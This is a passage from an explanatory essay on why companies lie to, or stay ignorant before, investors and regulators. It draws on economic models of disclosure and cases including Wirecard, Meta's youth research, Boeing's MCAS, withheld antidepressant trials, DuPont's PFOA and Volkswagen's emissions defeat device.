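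Investors aren't fooled, but the firm would still lose money by being honest. If it claimed its true value of $40 million, investors would subtract the usual $5 million and pay only $35 million, so the firm would save $2.5 million in lying costs but lose $5 million on its share price. The weakest firms exaggerate less, because a firm at the bottom has no worse firm to distinguish itself from.

No firm can claim to be worth more than $100 million, so firms worth more than about $92 million all claim that amount, and investors value each of them at $96 million. Kartik's main result is that investors can tell weaker firms apart, while the strongest firms all make the same claim. If forgery became half as expensive, the usual exaggeration would double to $10 million, and every firm worth more than about $84 million would make the top claim.

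*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) limits lies in a different way. The sender's findings determine which messages it can send, and the receiver can't see what the sender investigated. Suppose a finance company and a bank both initially think there is a 50% chance that the company's loan book is sound. The bank will lend if it thinks the chance is at least 75%. An auditor issues a certificate whenever the company's private tests put the chance at 80% or more, so a company whose tests show 80% can pass for one whose tests show 95%.

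The bank takes the most skeptical view of the certificate, that the chance is exactly 80%, and still lends. The company therefore has no reason to learn more than it needs for the certificate. It chooses tests that will put the chance at either 80% or zero, and gets the certificate 62.5% of the time (because 62.5% of 80% is 50%). Although the company could have passed off an 80% result as a 95% one, it doesn't exaggerate in equilibrium. The bank learns everything the company knows, which is less than the company could have found out.

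Escudé proves that this kind of unraveling happens whenever the sender has a message that would improve its position even on the most skeptical reading. Without such a message, the sender can do no better than to learn and reveal nothing, and in the example the bank wouldn't lend. The receiver does best when only conclusive good news can be proved. If the auditor certified a loan book only when the tests left no doubt, the company would find out the truth and get the loan half of the time, but never for an unsound book.

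Both models assume that the receiver knows how easy it is to lie. Wirecard's investors probably misjudged this, since they treated an audited bank balance as almost impossible to fake. But even correct beliefs offer limited protection when forgery is rare. If one in fifty companies reporting €1.9 billion in cash had invented the whole balance, investors should value each such balance at about €1.86 billion. That valuation would be right on average, but anyone who had put all their savings into the company that forged its balance would still be ruined.

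### Who discovers fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and identifies who first exposed each one.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| The media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
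| The SEC | 7% |

People whose job is to check the accounts found fewer frauds than people who came across the evidence in other ways. An auditor sees what the company shows them, while an accounts clerk may have to create the false invoice. At Wirecard, for example, an employee and a newspaper exposed the fraud before the auditors did.

Employees have the best information about fraud but little reason to report it. Among whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

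These figures cover only frauds that somebody found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the rest by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and their accounts came under closer scrutiny. If those companies were no more dishonest than others, any additional fraud found among them must have been fraud that usually goes unnoticed.

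If close scrutiny exposes fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients and ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 3% of other companies, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of all fraud, and less if some of the former clients still escaped detection. The researchers found that it catches about a third. They estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a likely range of 7% to 14%.

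The estimate would be too high if Andersen had attracted or tolerated dishonest clients, but the researchers argue that its clients were similar to those of other large auditors before the scandal. Their definition of securities fraud is also much wider than forgery and includes misleading statements like those at issue in *Basic*, so the estimate does not mean that one large company in ten is inventing bank balances.

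### What AI adds to forgery

Generative AI makes it easy to forge convincing documents, and the best-documented examples are expense claims that employees use to defraud their employers. AppZen, which checks such claims, said that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. In the Tricolor case, prosecutors mention AI only when describing Chu's suggestion to use it to find keywords for a conversation with a lender.

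Large-scale fabrication doesn't require a language model. In 2021, while selling her student-finance company, Frank, to JPMorgan, Charlie Javice claimed it had more than 4 million customers when it had fewer than 300,000. She paid a mathematics professor $18,000 to generate data for the missing ones. The bank bought the company for $175 million, and a jury convicted Javice of fraud in 2025. A language model could now do similar work for a few dollars, and could add emails and contracts that are consistent with one another. Auditors often catch forgers through inconsistencies between documents, so this consistency may matter more than the quality of any single forgery.

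Better forgeries matter less if the auditor never relies on the company's documents. An image generator can produce a convincing letter from Bank of America, but it can't change the balance in the bank's system. The auditor may still be deceived about who is answering, however. Wirecard reportedly arranged video calls between EY's staff and accomplices posing as employees of the Philippine banks. In early 2024, fraudsters used AI instead of accomplices to impersonate the finance chief of the engineering firm Arup and several colleagues on a video call, and an employee in Hong Kong sent them about $25 million. An auditor who logs in to the bank's confirmation service, using an address obtained independently, is much harder to deceive this way.

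## Can a company avoid disclosure by choosing not to know?

A company can avoid disclosing a hazard by never looking for it, but only if outsiders believe it hasn't looked and courts accept ignorance as an excuse. The classic result leaves this option out because it assumes the firm did not choose what there is to know (premise 6). But companies do decide which questions to ask about their own products. Court records and leaked documents describe companies that rejected studies, ended them early or kept the results to themselves.

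### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analyzed this choice in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller can test a product for free and prove the result, but can't prove that it hasn't run a test.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or hazardous and has 100 potential customers. Eighty will buy it if there is at least a 50% chance that it is safe. The other 20 insist on proof that it is safe, and nobody will buy it if they know it is hazardous.

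| Situation | Sales without a test | Average sales with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Customers assume that a silent seller hasn't tested | 80 | 90 |
| Customers assume that a silent seller found a hazard | 0 | 50 |
| The law makes sellers publish any test result | 80 | 50 |

If customers assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, the seller does best by testing in secret. It publishes a good result and sells 100 units, or hides a bad one and still sells 80. But customers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller has tested and found a hazard. The seller then has to test, because an untested product wouldn't sell at all. Unraveling is complete, and the seller averages 50 sales instead of the 80 it would have made if it could have proved that it hadn't tested.

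A duty to publish test results effectively supplies that proof. If customers trust sellers to obey the law, they take silence to mean that there was no test, and 80 of them buy. Testing would reduce average sales to 50, so the seller doesn't test. A law meant to inform customers therefore leaves them knowing less. This result depends on how many customers would buy an untested product. If only 40 would, the seller would test even with the duty.

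### When testing is expensive

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that testing is expensive and that consumers can't see what it costs each firm. Some firms therefore don't test, and firms with bad results can stay silent and pass as untested, as in Dye's model. But here the number of uninformed firms depends on how many choose to test.

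For example, suppose 100 firms each make a different product, and half of the products are hazardous. Thirty firms would test if they had to publish the results, and 80 would test if they could hide them.

| | Duty to disclose | No duty |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that prove their product is safe | 15 | 40 |
| Firms that reveal a hazard | 15 | 0 |
| Firms that hide a hazard | 0 | 40 |
| Firms that never test | 70 | 20 |

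Without the duty, consumers know that 40 products are safe, but they can't identify the ten safe products among those of the 60 silent firms. With the duty, they get 15 specific warnings and 15 proofs of safety. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either system can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple rule for when each is better.

The case for letting firms hide results is that they may otherwise test too little. When demand for a product falls linearly with its price, a firm that must disclose its results receives only half of the social value of the information, and consumers get the rest by making better choices. The option to hide bad results gives the firm more reason to test, which partly corrects the underinvestment in testing.

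*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) had reached a different conclusion about sellers. In its model, voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on information, and requiring sellers to disclose is good for society. The earlier stock market example shows how this overspending can happen. With a quarter of firms uninformed and a silence price of about $33 million, an uninformed firm would gain $22 million on average by learning its value and disclosing only good news. But if the information only changes the share price, this gain comes entirely at other people's expense.

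Shavell reached a different conclusion about buyers, who may need the right to stay silent. If an oil company had to tell a landowner about any oil it found, it would have little reason to pay for a survey before offering to buy the land.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a later paper, shows that a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome when sellers know more than buyers even before they investigate. Companies probably have this advantage in most cases, since their engineers and doctors often have suspicions before anyone proposes a study. Polinsky and Shavell point out that consumers should then be wary of an untested product even under a duty to disclose, because the firms with the worst suspicions have the most reason not to test.

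A government could order the tests, but it has to know which ones to order. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and didn't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Companies that design their own tests may prefer crude ones. *Test Design* predicts that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates will tend to dominate the market, and that a higher passing standard could make them more informative.

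### Liability for what a company should have known

Under some laws, a company's liability depends largely on what it knows. Securities fraud under Rule 10b-5 requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness. An American privacy law for children under 13 applies to a general-audience website only if the operator actually knows it is collecting a child's data. Such rules give a company a reason to avoid learning facts that could make it liable.

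Product liability law often goes further. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers must have the knowledge of an expert in their field and must test their products. Under this standard, a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about but didn't.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in injuries. A $1 million test would reveal the danger in time for a warning, but the warning would reduce profits by $40 million. Testing, and warning if the product is dangerous, costs the company $5 million on average. If courts hold it liable only for known dangers, not testing costs it nothing. If they hold it liable for what the test would have shown, not testing costs $10 million on average, so the company tests. But if victims can prove their case only one time in five, that average falls to $2 million, and the company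 again does better not to test.

A test can also create evidence against the company. If the test reveals a danger and the company does nothing, the victims' lawyers can use the results to argue for punitive damages.

Polinsky and Shavell don't model a duty to investigate. Their negligence rule covers only the care a firm takes in making the product, and it leaves their main results unchanged. They also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. If consumers receive full compensation, they don't need to know the risk, and the firm gains from knowing it because it can set a more accurate price. Strict liability works badly for a disease like lung cancer, which may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes.

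### Research never begun

There are few records of studies that companies chose not to start. In a 1968 memo, Philip Morris's research chief, Helmut Wakeham, referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" among tobacco companies to avoid biological research in their own laboratories. He believed that some of them were breaking it. The theory explains why companies would make such an agreement and why some would break it. The industry gained if nobody tested, but a company that could prove its brand was less harmful would have taken customers from the others.

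More recent allegations concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, court documents made public in October 2026 show that Meta rejected internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. The documents also describe a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health. A company can reject a study for ordinary reasons, such as poor design, and a summary of the documents doesn't give enough context to judge Meta's reasons.

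Doing too little research also makes a company's later reassurances less convincing. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a Meta safety executive told a Tennessee jury in 2026 that she saw no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" of Instagram. A former executive had testified at the same trial that Meta's definition of that term suffered from a lack of data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. If he was right, the fact that she saw no evidence of addiction is only weak evidence that there was none.

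### Research stopped

In the early 1980s, Philip Morris scientists Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The company had them withdraw a paper they had submitted to a journal and closed their laboratory in 1984. DeNoble told Congress about the work ten years later.

In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and had concealed and suppressed research. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. The tobacco evidence is much firmer than most of the evidence about Meta because a court heard both sides and made detailed findings.

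Exxon also ended a study that used an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the ocean from 1979 to 1982. Ending it is weak evidence that Exxon wanted to stay ignorant, because the company was cutting its budget as oil prices fell and its scientists continued to work on climate models.

Meta began a study called Project Mercury in 2020. According to a court filing by school districts and other plaintiffs, made public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on media coverage of the company. Meta replied that it stopped because the method was flawed, and that the study showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better after quitting.

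Meta's objection is reasonable because people know whether they have quit Facebook and their expectations may affect how they feel. But the usual response to a flawed study is to run a better one. In a large experiment, a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott had already found that people who left Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better on average. The result Meta rejected was plausible, though the effect may be small.

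A company can also cut an inquiry short because of its cost. Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told* reports a former employee's testimony that executives' anger over the cost, and pressure to finish, had weakened Facebook's investigation of outside app developers.

### Research finished but withheld

In a 1977 memo about a planned nicotine study, Philip Morris researcher William Dunn wrote that the company would pursue the subject vigorously if the study found no withdrawal effects. If the results resembled those for morphine, he wrote, "we will want to bury it." The seller in the first row of the testing table uses the same strategy, publishing good results and relying on customers not to suspect a bad result when it publishes nothing.

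Exxon is a less clear case of withholding. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that between 63% and 83% of the projections Exxon's scientists reported from 1977 to 2003 accurately predicted later warming. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Their average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

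Some of these projections appeared only in internal documents, but Exxon's scientists published others in academic journals, where outsiders could have learned much of what the company knew. Meanwhile, Exxon's advertising stressed doubt, as in a 2000 newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The researchers' main charge is that Exxon's public statements contradicted its own science, which is more accurate than saying it hid all of its research.

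Exxon says people who make such accusations have reached the wrong conclusions. In 2019, a New York judge rejected the state's claim that the company had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. That case did not decide whether Exxon had misled the public about climate science.

Meta's most famous withheld research became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this figure counted only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, including loneliness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

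The research relied on teenagers' own opinions, so it couldn't prove that Instagram caused harm. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in 2026 a senior Meta analyst cited the leak as a reason not to publish user research, saying people would misinterpret it. But if Meta had published the full survey in 2019, readers would have seen the favorable results along with the bad one.

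In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes blocking sensitive research. Sattizahn said his team was told to delete evidence from an interview in Germany where a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother.

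Meta called the accusations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said that privacy laws require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies related to virtual reality since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety. Those studies are evidence against the claim that Meta stopped asking about children altogether. But the total doesn't show which studies Meta refused or how much the lawyers changed.

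A company can also keep information from its own leaders. At a federal trial in August 2026, states showed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before its chief executive, Adam Mosseri, saw it. According to Law360's *'News To Me'*, the lawyers did this to reduce his "litigation exposure risk", and Mosseri testified that he hadn't known. Outsiders who ask what Meta knew may get different answers from its researchers and its executives.

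### What the Meta trials decided

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, and a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young user with addictive products and awarded $6 million. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026) says both juries concluded that Meta had misled users about safety. The center isn't a neutral observer, because its own people gave evidence.

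Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

The biggest case ended without a verdict. In August 2026, a federal trial opened in Oakland, California, over four states' claims that Meta had deliberately designed addictive features and hidden them from the public. About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The average annual payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Tennessee, which had told the jury in its own case that Meta's researchers saw harms but the public "warning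 never came", also announced a settlement that month.

These settlements leave the states' accusations unproven, including the claim that Meta hid its research. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026), so other juries may still judge the same documents.

### Does exposure lead companies to do less research?

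*Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) points out that Meta hired social scientists partly to show that it took the effects of its services seriously, and that their findings then became a liability in court. Other companies could conclude that not hiring such researchers is safer. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes growing concern since Haugen's leak that companies will do less sensitive research or restrict access to it.

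The concern that companies avoid research so they will have nothing to disclose is so far mostly unmeasured. The best evidence is the former employees' account of what happened inside Meta, which the company disputes. Measuring the effect across the industry would require lists of the studies that companies considered and rejected, which they don't publish. A drop in published papers wouldn't prove the effect, because a company might be doing the same research under its lawyers' supervision and claiming legal privilege over the results.

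Evidence from other areas suggests that the worry is realistic. American patent law allows a court to triple the damages against a company that knowingly infringes a patent. Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri wrote in 2003 that this rule had led companies to discourage their engineers from reading patents. Patents are public, so the engineers were avoiding information they could easily have obtained.

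Reducing penalties for violations that companies find themselves may help only a little. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency lowers fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that violations reported this way were typically relatively minor. They more often involved paperwork, and less often emissions, than the violations the agency found itself. Companies may have looked mainly for minor problems, or they may have found serious ones and not reported them.

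Another approach is to let someone outside the company choose what to investigate. Under the states' settlement, an independent auditor will assess how Meta carries out its new safety measures and how well they work. This would make it harder for Meta to stay ignorant, provided the auditor can get the necessary data and isn't limited to studies Meta has already done.

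## What do companies withhold from the regulators who approve their products?

Companies have withheld design changes, test results and evidence of harm from regulators who could have kept their products off the market. These regulators should be the most skeptical readers of what companies disclose, because they can refuse approval until a company proves that its product is safe, while investors have to put some price on a firm even when it stays silent. Regulators can also choose the questions, demand documents and punish lies.

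But a regulator can't apply the skeptical inference (premise 5) to a gap it hasn't noticed. A new aircraft has thousands of features, so it poses the same problem as Grossman's house, which has too many possible defects to list. The regulator often relies on tests the company designed and ran, which weakens premise 1 (outsiders can check the claim). It may also let the company's employees do part of the review.

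A legal duty to report changes can make the regulator less suspicious. Officials who trust a company to report changes will take its silence to mean that nothing has changed, as Moab said investors did with Macquarie. Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The flight-control system on the 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011. The plane had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose tilt up in a high-speed "wind-up turn". This corkscrew maneuver matters for certification but isn't part of a normal passenger flight. To counter the tilt, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

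Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve Boeing's 737 MAX. One decided whether the plane was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training would have required a full-flight simulator, making the plane more expensive for airlines to adopt.

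The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, signed in January 2021, includes a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true. It gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Boeing tells the training group that MCAS can activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound |
| Later | Boeing extends the range down to 20% of the speed of sound, which covers nearly all flight, and tells the airworthiness group but not the training group |
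| August 2016 | The training group provisionally chooses Level B |
| November 2016 | A Boeing technical pilot sees MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator, then asks the training group to delete MCAS from its report |
| January 2017 | He repeats the request, saying that MCAS operates far outside normal flight |
| July 2017 | The training group publishes its report, with Level B training and no mention of MCAS |
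| October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, killing 189 people, and the training group learns of the wider range |
| March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people, and the United States grounds the plane three days later |

In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The manuals and training materials for pilots at U.S. airlines didn't mention MCAS.

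Boeing's description of MCAS was true in 2015 and became false when the design changed. After the simulator session, the technical pilot told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them about the change. According to the statement, the deception began when they learned of the change and didn't tell the training group.

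The FAA's airworthiness group knew about the wider range, but the part of the agency that needed this information didn't know there was anything to ask for. Premise 3 (outsiders know that the firm is informed) therefore failed for that part of the agency.

Boeing's criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount it estimated simulator training would have cost, so the fine only took back what Boeing had expected to save. A fine of that size deters a company only if the company is certain to get caught. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families to compensate them for losses from the grounding and the crashes.

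### When the company's staff do the regulator's work

The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers. These employees must represent the FAA's interests while depending on Boeing for pay and promotion.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that these employees were independent enough. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The office made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open. One is for the training group to document its approvals formally, which might have made it harder for an outdated description of MCAS to go uncorrected.

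*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, and grossly insufficient oversight. The prosecutors took a narrower view and decided that Boeing didn't need an independent monitor, partly because the deception was not widespread and senior managers hadn't facilitated it.

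The House investigators also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. According to a summary in Business Jet Traveler, Boeing had no duty to share this result with the FAA or its customers. The investigators found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had raised safety concerns inside the company but had not passed them on to the agency. A regulator that delegates its review to company employees may therefore not hear from the people who best know what it should ask.

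### How the criminal case ended

The 2021 agreement postponed Boeing's prosecution on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. If Boeing had kept to the terms for three years, it could have expected the charge to be dropped. But in May 2024, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent and detect fraud. According to the timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which Judge Reed O'Connor rejected in December 2024.

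In May 2025, prosecutors agreed to drop the case, and O'Connor dismissed it that November. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor said that the deal didn't secure the accountability needed for public safety, but that he had no authority to reject it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

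Some of the victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in March that prosecutors hadn't violated the families' rights in making the 2025 deal, and that it had no power to review the dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It also said the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone. The families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

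Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. A jury acquitted him of all charges in March 2022, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Flying reported that one juror thought the problem was more a failure of communication by the company and the regulator. Boeing admitted to the deception, but no court has convicted the company or any individual of it. In a separate civil case in August 2026, Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*.

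### Drug trials that doctors never read about

Drug companies have to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) much fuller information than they give doctors. They must submit their plans before they start the trials they will use to seek approval, so the agency knows which results to expect and how the company intended to measure success. This makes a failed trial difficult to hide from the agency. Doctors rely mostly on medical journals, where for a long time companies could publish what they liked.

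In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the two sources for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The counts below come from a summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*.

| | Positive, according to the FDA | Negative or questionable, according to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as negative or questionable | 0 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials were positive (48 of 51), compared with only 51% in the FDA's files (38 of 74). The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. The drugs still beat a placebo on average in the FDA's data, so doctors were right that they worked but overestimated how well.

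The share of trials that companies left unpublished varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that companies published every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) but left out 60% of sertraline (Zoloft) trials. A doctor using journals to compare the two drugs would have seen all the fluoxetine trials but only a selection of the sertraline trials.

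Published trials can still misrepresent their results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Researchers reported ten negative trials as positive by omitting unfavorable outcomes or changing the main outcome. The abstracts of another five negative trials concluded that the treatment worked.

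### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

Trial registration is meant to give everyone the advance notice of a trial that the FDA gets. Before enrolling patients, the sponsor lists the trial in a public database, along with its design and main outcome. Outsiders can then see if the results never appear, or if the published paper features a different outcome from the one registered.

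The American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few sponsors used it at first. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. In 2007, Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) report in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that the gap between the journals and the FDA's files has narrowed. They examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Sponsors reported 47% of the negative trials accurately in journals (7 of 15), compared with 11% for the older drugs (4 of 37, on a slightly revised count). Journal articles still overstated the newer drugs' benefits, but by about half as much in absolute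 terms.

Trial results that a company gives to regulators can still be missing from the journals. The FDA had seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, two positive and five negative, and approved the drug. The company published only the two positive trials, so a doctor reading the journals would not have seen the five negative ones. The FDA's decision may still have been reasonable, because a trial can fail to detect the benefit of a drug that works.

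The paper's data suggest that registration helps. Of the 30 trials, 22 had a registry number, and all of those appeared in a journal in some form. Six of the eight without a number went unpublished, including all five negative trials of vilazodone. The unregistered trials were probably older, so changing attitudes could explain some of the difference. Turner and colleagues also note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have improved reporting without any new rules. Their sample is small, and the newest drug in it dates from 2013.

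Missing trial results are now visible, but compliance with the results law has been poor. In a 2020 Lancet paper, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% overall, and companies did better than universities. Sponsors have had little reason to fear the consequences of not reporting. The FDA didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, and in January 2022 Turner and colleagues estimated that more than $5 billion in fines had accrued but not been collected.

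### What DuPont didn't report

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information suggesting that one of its chemicals poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. For decades, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and evidence that the chemical had passed to a baby. It later found PFOA in local drinking water.

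The EPA learned of the 1981 results in 2001, from a lawyer who had obtained the company's documents by suing it. In 2004, the agency accused DuPont of breaking the reporting law. DuPont denied that the law required it to report, and settled in 2005 without admitting liability. It paid $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. This was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but DuPont's annual sales were more than $25 billion.

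PFOA was already in use when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, so DuPont could keep using it without proving it was safe. A drug company that submits nothing to the FDA can't sell its drug, but a chemical company that reported nothing about an existing chemical could keep making and using it. The EPA had no reason to be suspicious of that silence, because most companies reported nothing about most chemicals.

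Other companies besides DuPont also had unreported findings. In the early 1990s, the EPA offered to limit fines for companies that submitted overdue reports, and it received more than 10,000 reports. That number probably overstates the earlier violations. The offer capped each company's total fine at $1 million, so a cautious company could submit findings it wasn't sure it had to report while adding little to its fines.

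### Volkswagen's cars and the emissions test

Volkswagen made the US government's emissions test uninformative. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves in a laboratory. The software let the pollution controls work fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

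Unlike a forged bank letter, the test result was genuine, since the laboratory correctly measured the car's exhaust emissions. But a test is informative only if clean cars are more likely to pass it than dirty ones. Suppose that one car model in ten is dirty. If the test catches every dirty model, a pass proves that a model is clean. If every dirty model can recognize the test and lower its emissions, they all pass, and a model that passes still has a one-in-ten chance of being dirty.

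In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the results of emissions tests on three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a satisfactory explanation. The skeptical inference worked once the regulators had a specific question and could withhold approval of a product. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

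A company can also influence a test without using software. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running those tests to decide whether the 737 MAX could fly again.

### Which remedies would have helped?

A duty to submit all results would have covered Boeing's ten-second simulator test. In December 2020, Congress required plane makers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. But DuPont had a duty to report and didn't, so the regulator also needs some way to learn that a result exists. A duty to report can also discourage voluntary testing, as the previous section explained. This is less of a problem for new drugs, because companies must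 test them to get approval.

Registration deals with the first weakness by creating a record before anyone knows whether the results will be good. It restores premise 3, since outsiders know that the company ran the trial and should have a result. It suits planned experiments with a clear beginning and end, but it would have done little about a pilot's accidental discovery in a simulator or a blood test that DuPont ran on its own workers. Some journals go further with Registered Reports, deciding before a study begins whether to publish it. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few were major medical journals.

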